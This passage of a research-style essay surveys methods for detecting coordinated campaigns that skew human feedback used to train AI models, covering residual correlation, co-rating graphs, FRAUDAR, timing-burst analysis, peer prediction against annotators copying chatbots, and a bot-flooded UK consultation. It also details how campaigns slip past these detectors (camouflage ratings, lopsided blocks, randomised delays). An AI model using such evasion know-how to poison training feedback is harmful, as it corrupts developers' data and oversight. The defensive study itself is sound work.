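The model predicts rater u's rating of note n as r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n. The overall mean, μ, reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful, and leniency, i_u, is how much more readily this rater does so. Item quality, i_n, is the note's appeal after accounting for the other terms. The last term, f_u·f_n, is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

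Software estimates each rater's viewpoint without being given any information about their politics. It searches for the numbers that best reproduce the recorded ratings, and people who rated notes alike end up with similar viewpoints.

The difference between an actual rating and the predicted one is the residual. Residual correlation is agreement between raters that remains after the model has accounted for their viewpoints and the quality of the items. For two raters u and v, one can measure it as

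residual correlation = Σ e_u e_v / (√Σ e_u² × √Σ e_v²),

where e_u and e_v are their residuals on each item that both have rated. This is the same calculation as in FINDCOLLUDERS, with a personal prediction in place of the item's mean.

For example, suppose two raters both have a viewpoint of 0.8, the overall mean is 0.5, and leniency and quality are 0. The model predicts a rating of 0.9 for a note with a viewpoint of 0.5, and 0.1 for a note with a viewpoint of −0.5. Both raters mark both notes as helpful, which counts as 1. On the note from their own side, their residuals are 0.1 each, and the product is 0.01. On the note from the other side, their residuals are 0.9 each, and the product is 0.81. Their agreement on the second note counts 81 times as much because their politics doesn't explain it.

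Residual correlation can therefore reveal a campaign that changes how its members judge particular answers, for instance by telling them to reject any answer that uses a certain term. But if organisers only persuade people to rate more often, and those people rate as they always would have, the model predicts their ratings correctly and little or no residual correlation appears. The method would miss the 4 per cent minority in the earlier example, which tripled its turnout and moved the result by about 4 points.

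Honest raters can also have correlated residuals if the model leaves out something they share. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings with two viewpoint factors instead of one. The first followed left–right politics. The second was almost as large, and they interpret it as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding it improved predictions of ratings left out of the fit, while a third factor helped little.

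Two strangers who distrust health agencies will therefore agree about vaccine notes more often than their left–right positions predict. A detector with a single viewpoint factor would treat this extra agreement as a sign of coordination. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model gives everyone equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, so careful raters might also stand out.

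Adding factors reduces these errors but creates another. If a bloc supplies many of the ratings on a topic, the software may fit a factor to the bloc's own voting, and its members will look like people who happen to share a viewpoint. A similar problem may arise in legislatures. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research showing that when parties are strongly polarised, a single dimension can fit legislators' votes well even if they disagree among themselves on several issues. That dimension may partly measure party discipline. A developer could reduce the problem by estimating raters' viewpoints from their ratings on other topics, or from ratings made before the suspected campaign began.

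### Workers who share a chatbot

Paid annotators who paste their questions into the same chatbot also give matching answers without contacting one another. This common cause is easier to remove, because the developer can ask a chatbot the same questions.

In *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) used a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that score people by how their answers relate to other people's when nobody knows the right answers. In the standard version they started from, a worker gains a point for giving the same answer as a peer to the same question, and loses a point if their answer to one question matches the peer's answer to a different question. The deduction cancels agreement that has nothing to do with the question, such as when two people always pick the first option.

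Zhang and colleagues also required the developer's own chatbot to have given the same answer to both questions. Suppose it preferred the first option in both. Two workers who copy it will always agree, both on the same question and across the two questions, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Two careful workers might agree 75 per cent of the time on the same question but only 55 per cent across questions, for an average score of 0.20. A score near zero suggests that a worker adds little to the chatbot's answers.

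One of the team's tests used 10,461 preference pairs, each rated by two ordinary annotators and two experts. Nobody knew which of the real workers had cheated, so the team replaced some of them with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer. The team measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen genuine worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Guessing would give 0.5.

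| Data | New method | Same method without chatbot answers | Simple agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Hateful comments | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Offensive comments | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Toxic comments | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The gain was large on preference pairs, the kind of data most relevant to training, but small on comments. Some genuine workers still scored below the average cheater, so a low score alone would be weak evidence of cheating.

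The method also depends on the developer asking the same chatbot the cheaters used. When the models differed, much of the cheaters' agreement often remained. Even with the same model, conditioning on its answers reduced the correlation without removing it. Zhang and colleagues prove that cheaters who share a signal the developer's chatbot doesn't capture can sometimes score higher than they would by answering honestly.

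That result suggests the method should not be used unchanged to detect campaigns. Zhang and colleagues treat the agreement that remains as evidence of human effort. Members of a campaign who follow the same guide would agree with one another for reasons that no chatbot explains, and could earn excellent scores. A campaign detector can reuse only the step of removing a known common cause, and has to treat the remaining agreement as a possible sign of coordination.

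### What is still untested

Using residual correlation to find ideological campaigns would extend this work, but none of the studies discussed here tested it. Wojcik and colleagues built the viewpoint model to select helpful notes, and Andreou and Sirivianos showed that it can predict unseen ratings. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues caught real people, but they were copying product ratings for money. Zhang and colleagues used real preference pairs but simulated the cheaters. A proper test would need AI feedback from both a known campaign and a like-minded community that had not organised, to see whether the method could tell them apart.

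Such a test would be hard to run in practice, because residual correlation requires people to rate the same items. Chatbot users rarely do, since the model writes a new answer for each of them, and neither do Arena's visitors, who write their own prompts. A developer would first have to group similar cases, for example by treating all answers that favour stricter immigration limits as one item, and the findings would depend on how it grouped them. A consultation that shows the same prompts to many people suits the method much better.

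Unrelated raters can also match by chance. With 20 shared items, they will often have a correlation of 0.2 or more in either direction. Since 10,000 raters form about 50 million pairs, some pairs will match very closely by chance alone. By a standard approximation, a detector would need around 750 shared items to distinguish a true residual correlation of 0.2 from the strongest chance correlation among those pairs. Few volunteers will rate that many. Pooling the evidence from a whole group requires far fewer items per person, but the detector then has to find the group, for instance by searching a network of raters.

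### A shared guide and a shared upbringing

People need something in common to coordinate, so some detectors look for coordination within groups that share a background. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) proposes a way to find rings of scientific reviewers who manipulate scores together. The method groups reviewers by research interests and affiliations, checks each group's scores for unexpected patterns, and then tries to remove the "innocent bystanders" from the most suspicious groups. In political feedback, a shared background is also one of the main reasons honest people agree, so bystanders may be much harder to separate from the ring.

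Suppose an advocacy organisation sends 50 raters a one-page guide to judging answers about education. The guide recommends marking down any answer that discusses home schooling without mentioning parents' rights. Another 50 raters have never been in contact with each other, but they all grew up in home-schooling families and learned to notice the same omission. Both groups mark down the same answers, and by more than their positions on a left–right scale predict. If they do so equally often, the two groups have the same residual correlation.

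More ratings would give a more precise estimate of that correlation, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same ratings. A developer could add a factor for attitudes to home schooling, which would clear the second group of suspicion, but it would also clear the first.

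## Finding groups in the graph of who rated what

An advocacy group that gives its members a guide to judging answers about education also has to get them to rate such answers, preferably the same ones. This leaves a trace regardless of how the members vote, because they rated the same few items out of thousands. Strangers who share a view have less reason to rate the same items, though a common interest can lead them to do so.

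Researchers represent these choices as a bipartite graph, with a node for each rater on one side, a node for each item on the other, and a link between each rater and every item they rated. Removing the items turns it into a co-rating graph, which links any two raters who rated an item in common and weights the link by the number of items they share. If Ana rated items 1, 2 and 3, Ben rated 2, 3 and 4, and Chloe rated only 4, then Ana and Ben have a link of weight 2, Ben and Chloe have a link of weight 1, and Ana and Chloe have none. To use the votes as well, a developer can split each item into a thumbs-up node and a thumbs-down node, so that only raters who agreed on an item share a node.

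### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose that 100,000 raters each pick 50 of 10,000 items at random. Two of them will share 50 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.25 items on average, so a pair who share five looks suspicious. Tumminello and Miccichè (2010), in *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems*, calculated the odds of such overlaps with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from an urn without replacement. The probability that two raters share exactly X items is

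P(X) = C(50, X) × C(9,950, 50 − X) / C(10,000, 50),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. Adding up the probabilities for five or more shared items gives about 4.6 in a million. But 100,000 raters form about 5 billion pairs, so around 22,800 innocent pairs will share at least five items. If 50 is only the average, because each rater decides on each item independently, the figures rise to about 7 in a million and 33,000 pairs.

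A detector therefore needs a stricter test before it treats a link as evidence. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of tests. Dividing 0.05 by 5 billion gives 1 in 100 billion, and two raters must share at least nine of their 50 items to pass. With a threshold this strict, a campaign with seven target items might not produce any valid links. *Core of communities in bipartite networks* (2017) warns that the correction usually misses many real links, and also uses a milder correction that limits the share of false links among those it keeps.

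The urn formula also assumes that every item is equally popular. Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, show that in a sparse graph, uneven popularity multiplies the expected overlap by roughly

1 + (variance of ratings per item) / (mean ratings per item)².

If a tenth of the items attract half of the ratings, the multiplier is about 2.8. Large overlaps are rare, so even a modest rise in the average makes them much more common. If raters choose items independently, the number of innocent pairs sharing five or more items rises from 33,000 to about 3.8 million.

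Catalano and Mantegna also measured the error on real networks, none of which involved ratings. As a benchmark, they shuffled the links many times while keeping the number of links at every node on both sides fixed. In a network of countries and the products they export, the urn formula accepted 1,532 pairs of countries, while the benchmark accepted 672. In a network of recipes, where popularity was nearly even, the urn formula accepted no false pairs and missed 80 of the benchmark's 373. A formula that allowed for popularity on average accepted no false pairs in any network, but missed between 31 and 57 per cent of the benchmark's links. Shuffling is more accurate but slow, because a developer would need at least 100 billion shuffles to establish a probability of 1 in 100 billion.

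None of these baselines accounts for shared interests. If 1,000 gardeners each rated 50 of the 500 answers about gardening, choosing at random and without coordinating, each pair would share five answers on average, and about 24,000 of the 499,500 pairs would share nine or more. All of those pairs would pass the Bonferroni test, even though it was strict enough to produce almost no false links among 100,000 people without a common interest.

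### FRAUDAR's search for dense blocks

Testing pairs one at a time ignores a campaign's most distinctive feature, which is that many people overlap on the same items. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, presented an algorithm that searches the two-sided graph directly for a dense block, meaning a set of raters and items with many links between them. They designed it to catch bought followers and fake reviews. It gives each set S of raters and items the score

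g(S) = (suspicion of the nodes in S + weight of the links within S) / (number of nodes in S).

In the simplest version, nodes have no suspicion scores of their own and every link counts as 1, so a group's score is its number of links divided by its number of nodes. Ten raters who all rated the same eight items have 80 links and 18 nodes, so the group scores 80/18 ≈ 4.4. A background of 1,000 raters and 1,000 items with five ratings per rater has 5,000 links and 2,000 nodes, so it scores 2.5. Dividing by the number of nodes favours large blocks. If the score were the share of possible links, one person who rated one item would get the maximum score.

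No computer can check every possible set, so FRAUDAR works backwards:

1. Start with all raters and all items.
2. Remove the node that takes the least suspicion and link weight with it.
3. Repeat until nothing is left.
4. Return the set that had the highest score along the way.

In the example, each background rater has five links, each of the ten raters in the block has at least eight, and each item in the block has at least ten. As long as any background rater remains, some node has five links or fewer, so the algorithm removes that node before any in the block. Once the background raters are gone, any remaining background items have no links, so the algorithm removes them too. The score rises from about 2.5 to 4.4, then falls to 4.2 when the algorithm removes one of the ten raters, so it returns exactly the block.

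The result always scores at least half as high as the best possible set. To see why, suppose the best set has score s. Each of its nodes must contribute at least s, because otherwise removing that node would raise the score. Just before the algorithm removes its first node from the best set, that node still contributes at least s. Since the algorithm always picks the node with the smallest contribution, every other remaining node also contributes at least s. Adding up these contributions counts each link twice, once for each end, so the total weight is at least s/2 times the number of remaining nodes, and the score at that point is at least s/2.

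This guarantee covers only density, so the algorithm may return an honest group if it is denser than the campaign. Hooi and colleagues acknowledge that the densest honest groups largely determine how hard fraud is to find.

To stop popular items from dominating, FRAUDAR weights each rating by 1/log(d + 5), where d is the number of ratings the item has. A rating counts as 0.37 if the item has ten ratings and 0.14 if it has 1,000.

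This choice also defeats camouflage, in which members rate unrelated items to look normal. If each of the ten raters adds 20 ratings elsewhere, only 29 per cent of their ratings go to the targeted items. The block's score stays the same, because it still has 80 links and 18 nodes, and the weights depend only on how many ratings the targeted items received. If the weights depended on how active the raters were, camouflage would work, because each extra rating would reduce the weight of all that member's links.

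Hooi and colleagues first tested FRAUDAR on simulated fraud. They took Amazon data with 2,000 users and 2,000 products and added 200 fake users who reviewed 200 other products. When each fake user reviewed at least eight of those products (4 per cent), FRAUDAR's F1 score, which combines the share of culprits found with the share of accusations that are correct, was above 0.95, with or without camouflage.

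They then ran it on a 2009 snapshot of Twitter with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts, with 68 per cent of all possible links between them. People who checked a sample without knowing which accounts came from the block classed 57 per cent of the followers and 40 per cent of the followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25 per cent of other accounts of similar popularity. The block clearly contained a lot of fraud, but many of its accounts weren't confirmed as fraudulent despite the high density of links.

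For sincere campaigns, I think the shape of the block is a bigger problem than camouflage.

 

A complete block of m raters and n items scores mn/(m + n), which is always less than n. If 1,000 volunteers all rate the same two answers, the block scores 2,000/1,002 ≈ 2.0, below the background's 2.5. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) confirmed experimentally that FRAUDAR handles such lopsided blocks badly. A movement can create these blocks by asking thousands of supporters to do one small task each, whereas a seller of fake reviews reuses a limited stock of accounts on many products.

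A moderator who already suspects one rater can search the graph around that person instead. *Constant-Factor Local Approximation for Bipartite Densest Subgraph* (2026) describes such a search, and the computation it needs doesn't grow with the size of the platform. If members camouflage their block by adding seven outside links for every link inside it, the density that the search guarantees falls to about a quarter.

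### Reviewer groups on Amazon

A dense block is only a reason to look more closely, and Mukherjee, Liu and Glance (2012) developed a method for doing so in *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews*. From 109,518 Amazon reviews by 53,469 people, they listed every group of two or more who had reviewed at least three of the same products, which gave them 7,052 candidate groups. In one group, three reviewers had given five stars to the same three products within four days. Each reviewer looked genuine alone, and readers had unanimously voted five of the nine reviews helpful.

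The method, GSRank, gives each group a suspicion score based on signs such as similar wording, early reviews and ratings far from everyone else's. Some of these signs need timestamps. It then raises the scores of products that suspicious groups reviewed, the people who reviewed those products, and the groups those people belong to. It repeats this calculation until the scores settle.

Eight employees of two online shopping companies judged 2,431 of the groups and agreed closely (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance). GSRank ranked a group the judges considered spam above one they didn't 93 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on how strictly the researchers defined spam. The best competing method did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time.

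Those figures are less impressive than they look, because the judges had received a list of warning signs that overlapped with the ones GSRank uses. The test therefore partly measured whether the software and the judges applied the same signs. The labels do show that reviewing the same products is weak evidence of spam, since 62 per cent of the groups did not count as spam even under the looser definition. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of people who all review the iPod, the iPhone and the iPad.

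Like the likelihood test, GSRank would penalise honest minorities on political questions, because a group gets a higher spam score if its ratings differ from everyone else's.

### Coordination networks on social media

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to Twitter in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, with shared posts, pictures or hashtags in place of products. One of their five case studies covered 11,669 accounts that discussed the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. They linked each account to the messages it had reposted, gave popular messages less weight, and compared every pair of accounts by cosine similarity. They then kept the strongest 0.5 per cent of links between accounts and treated each connected cluster as a likely coordinated group. Two clusters stood out, one supporting the White Helmets and one opposing them.

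Pacheco and colleagues checked their method's accuracy by reading the accounts' posts. Nearly all the accounts in the White Helmets clusters appeared coordinated, but without a list of all the coordinated accounts, the researchers couldn't tell how many they had missed. Another weakness is that their rule keeps the most similar 0.5 per cent of links even if nobody has coordinated. They suggested that future work compare the links with a random baseline.

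They stress that their method can't establish intent, and that people with good motives coordinate too. The largest cluster in their study of the 2018 US elections contained 404 accounts that had posted through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent the president a message on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. If those users were real people who wanted stricter gun laws, this was close to a sincere campaign, but it looked like any other cluster in the graph.

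Later researchers had better data to test on. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, compared 20 methods on 26 influence operations with labelled accounts. Simply counting shared reposts came last. The best method on their main measure combined four kinds of activity and gave more weight to actions close together in time. It also divided each shared item's weight by one less than the number of accounts that shared it, so an item shared by only two accounts counted 100 times as much as one shared by 101.

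### When a group is too small to find

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) derives limits on how large and how distinctive a group must be for any method to find it. Each pair of accounts gets a p-value, the probability that independent accounts would match at least as closely. The paper computes p-values from timing, but the limits also apply to p-values from other sources, as long as those for independent pairs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. P-values from counts of shared items meet that condition only roughly, and hardly at all when most pairs share nothing.

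Innocent pairs then have a typical p-value of 0.37 (the geometric mean). Members of a coordinated group have a lower one. For a platform with 100,000 accounts, the formulas give these approximate limits:

| Size of group | No test is reliable if members' typical p-value is above | Fast tests work if it is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

A group of 1,000 raters can be detected even if its members match only slightly better than chance, because it contains almost half a million pairs. A group of 100 has under 5,000 pairs, so its members must match very closely to be detected. Even then, a test may show only that the group exists, and identifying its members is at least as hard as detecting it.

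The same researchers also tried to recover the 26 operations. When they told their method how large the group was, its best median F1 score was 0.62, for accounts that reposted the same posts. Under one baseline, 51 of the networks fell in the range where detection should be impossible. The search still returned a group that was significantly denser than chance in 47 of them, but the median F1 score was zero. The groups were really there in the graph, but most of their members were not part of the operation. A developer who finds a dense group with a tiny p-value therefore can't conclude from that alone that it is a campaign.

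Scores from these operations may also overstate how well the methods work, because the labels cover accounts conspicuous enough for the platform to catch. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä suspect that better-hidden operations are missing from the data.

### Graph neural networks

The methods so far use hand-written formulas, whereas a graph neural network learns from labelled examples what a suspicious part of the graph looks like. Each of its layers combines a node's features with those of its neighbours. After two layers, the network's description of a rater reflects the items they rated and the other people who rated them. *ALETHEIA* (2025) applies such networks to influence campaigns on social media.

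They suit the problem in principle, since they can combine links with text, account age and anything else a developer records. But Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues point out that these methods need many labelled examples, are hard to explain and can become outdated as manipulators adapt. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) adds that each archive of past campaigns reflects one operation in one period.

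An AI developer without a confirmed campaign in its own data would have to train a network on examples from elsewhere, probably from state operations or review fraud. That network might detect hired accounts but miss volunteers, or it might flag volunteers without providing a reason they could dispute.

### Real people with one account each

Paper bidding at computer science conferences is a closer match for sincere campaigns than Twitter is. Reviewers use their real names, mostly have one account each, and bid on the papers they want to review. Some form rings and bid on each other's papers. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues tested whether dense-block methods, including FRAUDAR, could find such rings in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024). They planted simulated rings in two datasets, one of real bids from 596 reviewers and one of synthetic bids from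 2,483.

The methods did poorly. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the group returned by the best method overlapped with the true ring by only 31 per cent on average. A method that named ten people and got five right would score 5/15, or 33 per cent. Colluders who avoided detection could still get up to 30 per cent of the ring's papers assigned to one another in the first dataset and 24 per cent in the second.

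Honest specialists made detection harder because they also bid heavily on one another's work. Jecmen and colleagues conclude that bids alone are not enough and recommend also using other information, such as how well a paper matches a reviewer's own publications. For AI feedback, the equivalent might be a rater's past interests, which would help show whether a sudden enthusiasm for answers about immigration was unusual for that rater.

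### What AI feedback leaves in the graph

How much of this carries over depends on who decides what each rater sees. If a developer assigns 50 of 10,000 items to each rater at random, ten campaigners will give their eight target items a total of about 0.4 ratings on average, instead of 80. The dense block disappears, and so does most of the group's power to concentrate its votes. The members can still slant their ratings of whatever they receive, but the developer has to look for that in the ratings themselves, because the graph now reflects only the developer's random choices.

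Letting raters skip items brings back some of the structure. To reach one of the eight targets, a member would have to go through about 1,250 assigned items, which few volunteers would do and any developer could notice. A broader target is easier to reach. If 5 per cent of the items concern immigration, a member only has to skip 19 out of 20.

The graph retains the most structure when raters choose what to rate. In an open consultation where people pick the questions they answer, or on Community Notes, where X already looks for raters with suspiciously correlated ratings, organisers can send everyone to the same items, and the graph will show the overlap. Co-rating methods therefore have the most structure to analyse in the settings where a campaign can do the most damage by concentrating its votes.

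In private chats, users don't rate the same answers, so the co-rating graph has no links. Sorting the answers into topics lets us link users who rated the same topics, but if there are only 100 topics, two people who each rate answers on 20 of them will share four on average by chance.

Prompts may be a better trace of coordination than answers. An organiser who wants hundreds of people to rate a chatbot's views on a particular law will probably circulate a prompt, and many users will paste it in with small changes, so exact matching would miss some copies. Pacheco and colleagues had a similar problem with pictures, because Twitter gave every upload a new address. They matched pictures by colour instead, and found 59 addresses in one cluster that led to versions of the same image. A developer could likewise group prompts with similar wording, on Arena as well as in a chatbot. But people also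 copy prompts from popular posts for fun, so this would need a baseline for popularity, just as shared items do.

### Fans and speakers of small languages

Suppose a feedback site has 10,000 items, 300 of them in Welsh, and 200 Welsh speakers each rate 60 of the Welsh items. They form a block with 12,000 links and 500 nodes, which scores 24. The ten campaigners in the earlier example scored 4.4, so FRAUDAR would return the Welsh speakers first. Its popularity weighting makes this error more likely, because it treats ratings of little-known items as more suspicious, and few people outside the community can rate answers in Welsh. Fans of a television series who rate every answer about it would form the same kind of block.

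Language is fairly easy to allow for by comparing Welsh speakers with other people who rate Welsh answers. Two people who each rate 60 of the 300 Welsh answers should share 60 × 60 / 300 = 12 on average, which matches the Welsh speakers' actual average. Their overlap looks suspicious only against the whole site, where the expected number is 60 × 60 / 10,000 = 0.36. Two Welsh speakers who shared 40 items would still stand out.

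Shared interests are harder to account for. If a campaign supplies most of the people who rate answers about immigration, a baseline drawn only from those people can make the campaign look ordinary, just as a viewpoint factor can absorb a bloc's own voting. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä found the same trade-off on Twitter. Baselines that explained more of the accounts' behaviour as ordinary fitted the innocent accounts better, but they also hid some of the coordination.

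## Timing and account behaviour

Members of a campaign often rate the same answers on a single evening, because they act when the organiser's message arrives. Their ratings form a burst, a period with far more ratings than the usual rate predicts. Welsh speakers who aren't coordinating may also rate the same answers as one another over several months, but they have no reason to do it all on one evening.

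Timing is easier to study than most other clues, because RLHF datasets often include timestamps even when they don't identify the raters. With timestamps alone, a researcher can find a burst of feedback but can't tell whether the same people caused the next one.

### Measuring burstiness

Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and memory in complex systems*, proposed a simple measure based on the gaps between events:

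B = (s − m) / (s + m),

where m is the mean gap and s is the standard deviation of the gaps. Perfectly regular events have a B of −1. Events that occur at random at a constant rate have a B of about 0, because their gaps have a standard deviation equal to their mean. B approaches 1 when events come in tight clusters with long silences between them.

Take seven ratings of one answer over an hour. If one arrives every ten minutes, all six gaps are 10, s is 0 and B is −1. If six arrive a minute apart and the last comes 55 minutes later, the gaps are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 55. The mean is still 10, but s is about 20.1, so

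B = (20.1 − 10) / (20.1 + 10) ≈ 0.34.

Short series can't produce high values of B. With k gaps, s is at most m × √(k − 1), so B can't exceed 0.38 with six gaps or 0.17 with three. The average Arena user casts only a handful of votes, so B is nearly useless for individuals. It works better when calculated across all the ratings on a topic.

Ordinary activity is bursty too. Someone who rates one answer an hour for eight hours every day, then stops until the next morning, has a B of about 0.28. A developer should therefore compare a topic's B with its value in normal weeks, not with 0. A value near −1 may be more suspicious than a high one, because simple scripts often act at fixed intervals and people rarely do. However, a script can easily add random delays.

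B describes a whole series and doesn't show when a burst began. *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) solves this with a model that has two states, normal and busy, each with its own average rate. Software labels every gap as normal or busy and looks for the set of labels with the lowest total penalty. A gap adds a larger penalty if it fits its label badly, and every switch between states adds a penalty too.

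Suppose an answer gets one rating an hour in the normal state and four an hour in the busy state. Under the model, calling a gap of x hours busy instead of normal saves

ln 4 − 3x.

A ten-minute gap adds 0.89 to the score for a burst, while an hour-long gap subtracts 1.61. With a 5 per cent chance of changing state after each rating, each switch subtracts ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, so entering and leaving a burst subtracts 5.89. Six ten-minute gaps in a row add only 5.32 and don't count as a burst, but seven add 6.20 and do. A 40-minute pause in the middle subtracts just 0.61, compared with 5.89 for leaving the burst and returning, so the model keeps the burst in one piece.

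The analyst chooses the assumed chance that activity will switch into a burst. At 0.1 per cent, it would take sixteen ten-minute gaps to count as a burst. A lower chance reduces false alarms but misses small campaigns, and no setting can show who was behind a burst.

### Accounts that keep acting together

Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection*, used bursts of reviews to find fake reviewers on Amazon. They reasoned that a burst comes from either sudden popularity or a spam attack, and that spammers tend to appear in bursts with other spammers. Their method finds the bursts in each product's reviews and links reviewers who appear in the same burst. It estimates how likely each reviewer is to be a spammer from their own behaviour, such as how similar their reviews are to one another. An algorithm called loopy belief propagation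 then repeatedly adjusts each estimate to reflect those of linked reviewers, until the estimates settle.

The method beat strong competitors in both of the team's tests. In the first, experts judged a sample of the reviewers. In the second, the team trained a text classifier to separate flagged people's reviews from everyone else's, reasoning that accurate flags would make this easier. The second test wouldn't work for political feedback. Conservatives and liberals use different words, so a classifier could separate their comments well even if neither side had organised.

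Facebook faced a problem closer to rating, in which sellers of "likes" used many accounts to like the same pages. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu et al., 2013) defines lockstep behaviour as a group of accounts liking mostly the same pages, with the likes for each page falling in one short window. The windows for different pages can be weeks apart. Starting from a small seed, the algorithm adjusts its list of pages and windows to take in as many accounts as possible. This resembles the search for dense blocks, except that links count only if they also agree in time. Facebook was using the algorithm on a network of more than a billion people.

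*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that compares accounts in pairs and then clusters them. Two actions match if they have the same target and occur at about the same time. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct actions in their combined records. If each account rated 20 answers and eight ratings match, the similarity is 8 / (20 + 20 − 8) = 0.25. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Attackers had created some of these accounts and stolen others from real users.

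Adding time to the graph removes most chance overlaps. In the earlier example, 100,000 people each rated 50 of 10,000 items, and around 22,800 innocent pairs shared at least five items. If people spread their ratings evenly over 30 days, two people who rated the same item would do so within an hour of each other about 0.28 per cent of the time. The chance of this happening on all five shared items is about 1 in 6 trillion, so effectively none of the innocent pairs would remain.

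Chance matches reappear if news drives the ratings, because people who follow the same news can look like coordinated accounts. If each of the five items drew all its ratings in one four-hour evening after a story about it broke, two people who rated the same item would be within an hour of each other 44 per cent of the time, and about 370 of the innocent pairs would match on all five.

Organisers can also exploit fixed windows by letting members rate whenever they like during the week. *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoided a fixed window by training a neural network to estimate how much one account's activity raises the chance that another will act. The newest methods, such as those Iannucci and colleagues tested in 2025 and 2026, also treat timing as a matter of degree.

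These methods have worked most clearly against hired, fake or stolen accounts, which an operator reuses because new ones cost money. Volunteers might appear in only one or two bursts before losing interest. If they do keep coming back, their acting in lockstep shows that they respond to the same messages, as members of an advocacy group usually do.

### What set off the burst

Most bursts in AI feedback probably come from a news event or model release, a public call to action, or automation. If answers about immigration usually get 40 ratings a day and get 240 one Tuesday, a developer could check for each of these causes.

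The developer can first check ratings on subjects that the suspected campaign has no interest in. If a new model came out on Tuesday and those ratings rose by half, the same rise would bring immigration ratings to 60, leaving 180 unexplained. News about immigration could still account for the rest. To test for that, the developer needs immigration answers that people reacting to the news would rate but the campaign would ignore, and there may not be any.

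The developer can also trace where people came from. When someone follows a link, the browser often sends the site the address of the previous page, and an organiser may use a link with its own tag. If 150 of the 180 extra ratings came from one newsletter, the cause is fairly clear. But messaging apps often don't pass on an address, people who type in the site's address leave no previous page to trace, and a script can send a false address.

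Accounts that recur across bursts of ratings are a third clue. If 10,000 people are active on the site and two bursts involve 200 raters each, about 200 × 200 / 10,000 = 4 people should appear in both by chance. An overlap of 60 would be striking. But if the bursts are about immigration and only 1,000 people ever rate answers on that topic, the expected overlap is 40, and 60 is less striking.

Finally, the developer can ask whether enough people saw the news or the appeal to produce the burst. If a newsletter has 20,000 readers and 1 per cent of them usually respond to appeals, it should generate about 200 ratings, so it can't explain a burst of 5,000.

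| Cause | Items outside the topic | Where raters came from | Same accounts in later bursts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News event | Little change | Many sites and searches | Mainly the topic's regulars | Fits the audience for the news |
| Model release | Ratings rise too | Many sites and searches | Mainly the site's regulars | Fits interest in the model |
| Public call | Little change | One link, or unknown | Committed members | Fits the organiser's reach |
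| Automation | Little change | Missing or invented | Many, if the operator reuses accounts | Can exceed any plausible audience |

The shape of the burst gives a little more information. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function of a social system*, studied daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos. Bursts triggered by outside events rose abruptly, while those that spread from person to person built up gradually before the peak. Both kinds then declined gradually, at different speeds. A burst of ratings that stops abruptly would be unusual for people and might point to a script. But a television report and an organiser's email are both outside events, so the shape would not show which of them caused a burst.

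The causes can also combine. An organiser may send the email because of the television report, and an opponent may add a few thousand automated ratings the same night. None of the studies described here tested all four checks together on AI feedback.

### The UK vaping consultation

The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) describes an open eight-week consultation in late 2023 that drew 118,756 responses. Officials judged that bots had sent 90,835 of them and analysed the remaining 27,921. They said that the fraudulent responses didn't match the path a person takes through the form, and were often duplicates that arrived at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections).

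In October 2026, Maani and Gilmore published a study of the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control*, based on the consultation reports and a freedom of information request. Almost all the automated responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes and listed social media as where the respondent had heard about the consultation, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) adds that none contained written comments, and that all but two answered only three questions. If officials had counted every response, 81.3 per cent of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, whereas 79.6 per cent supported them once the bots were excluded.

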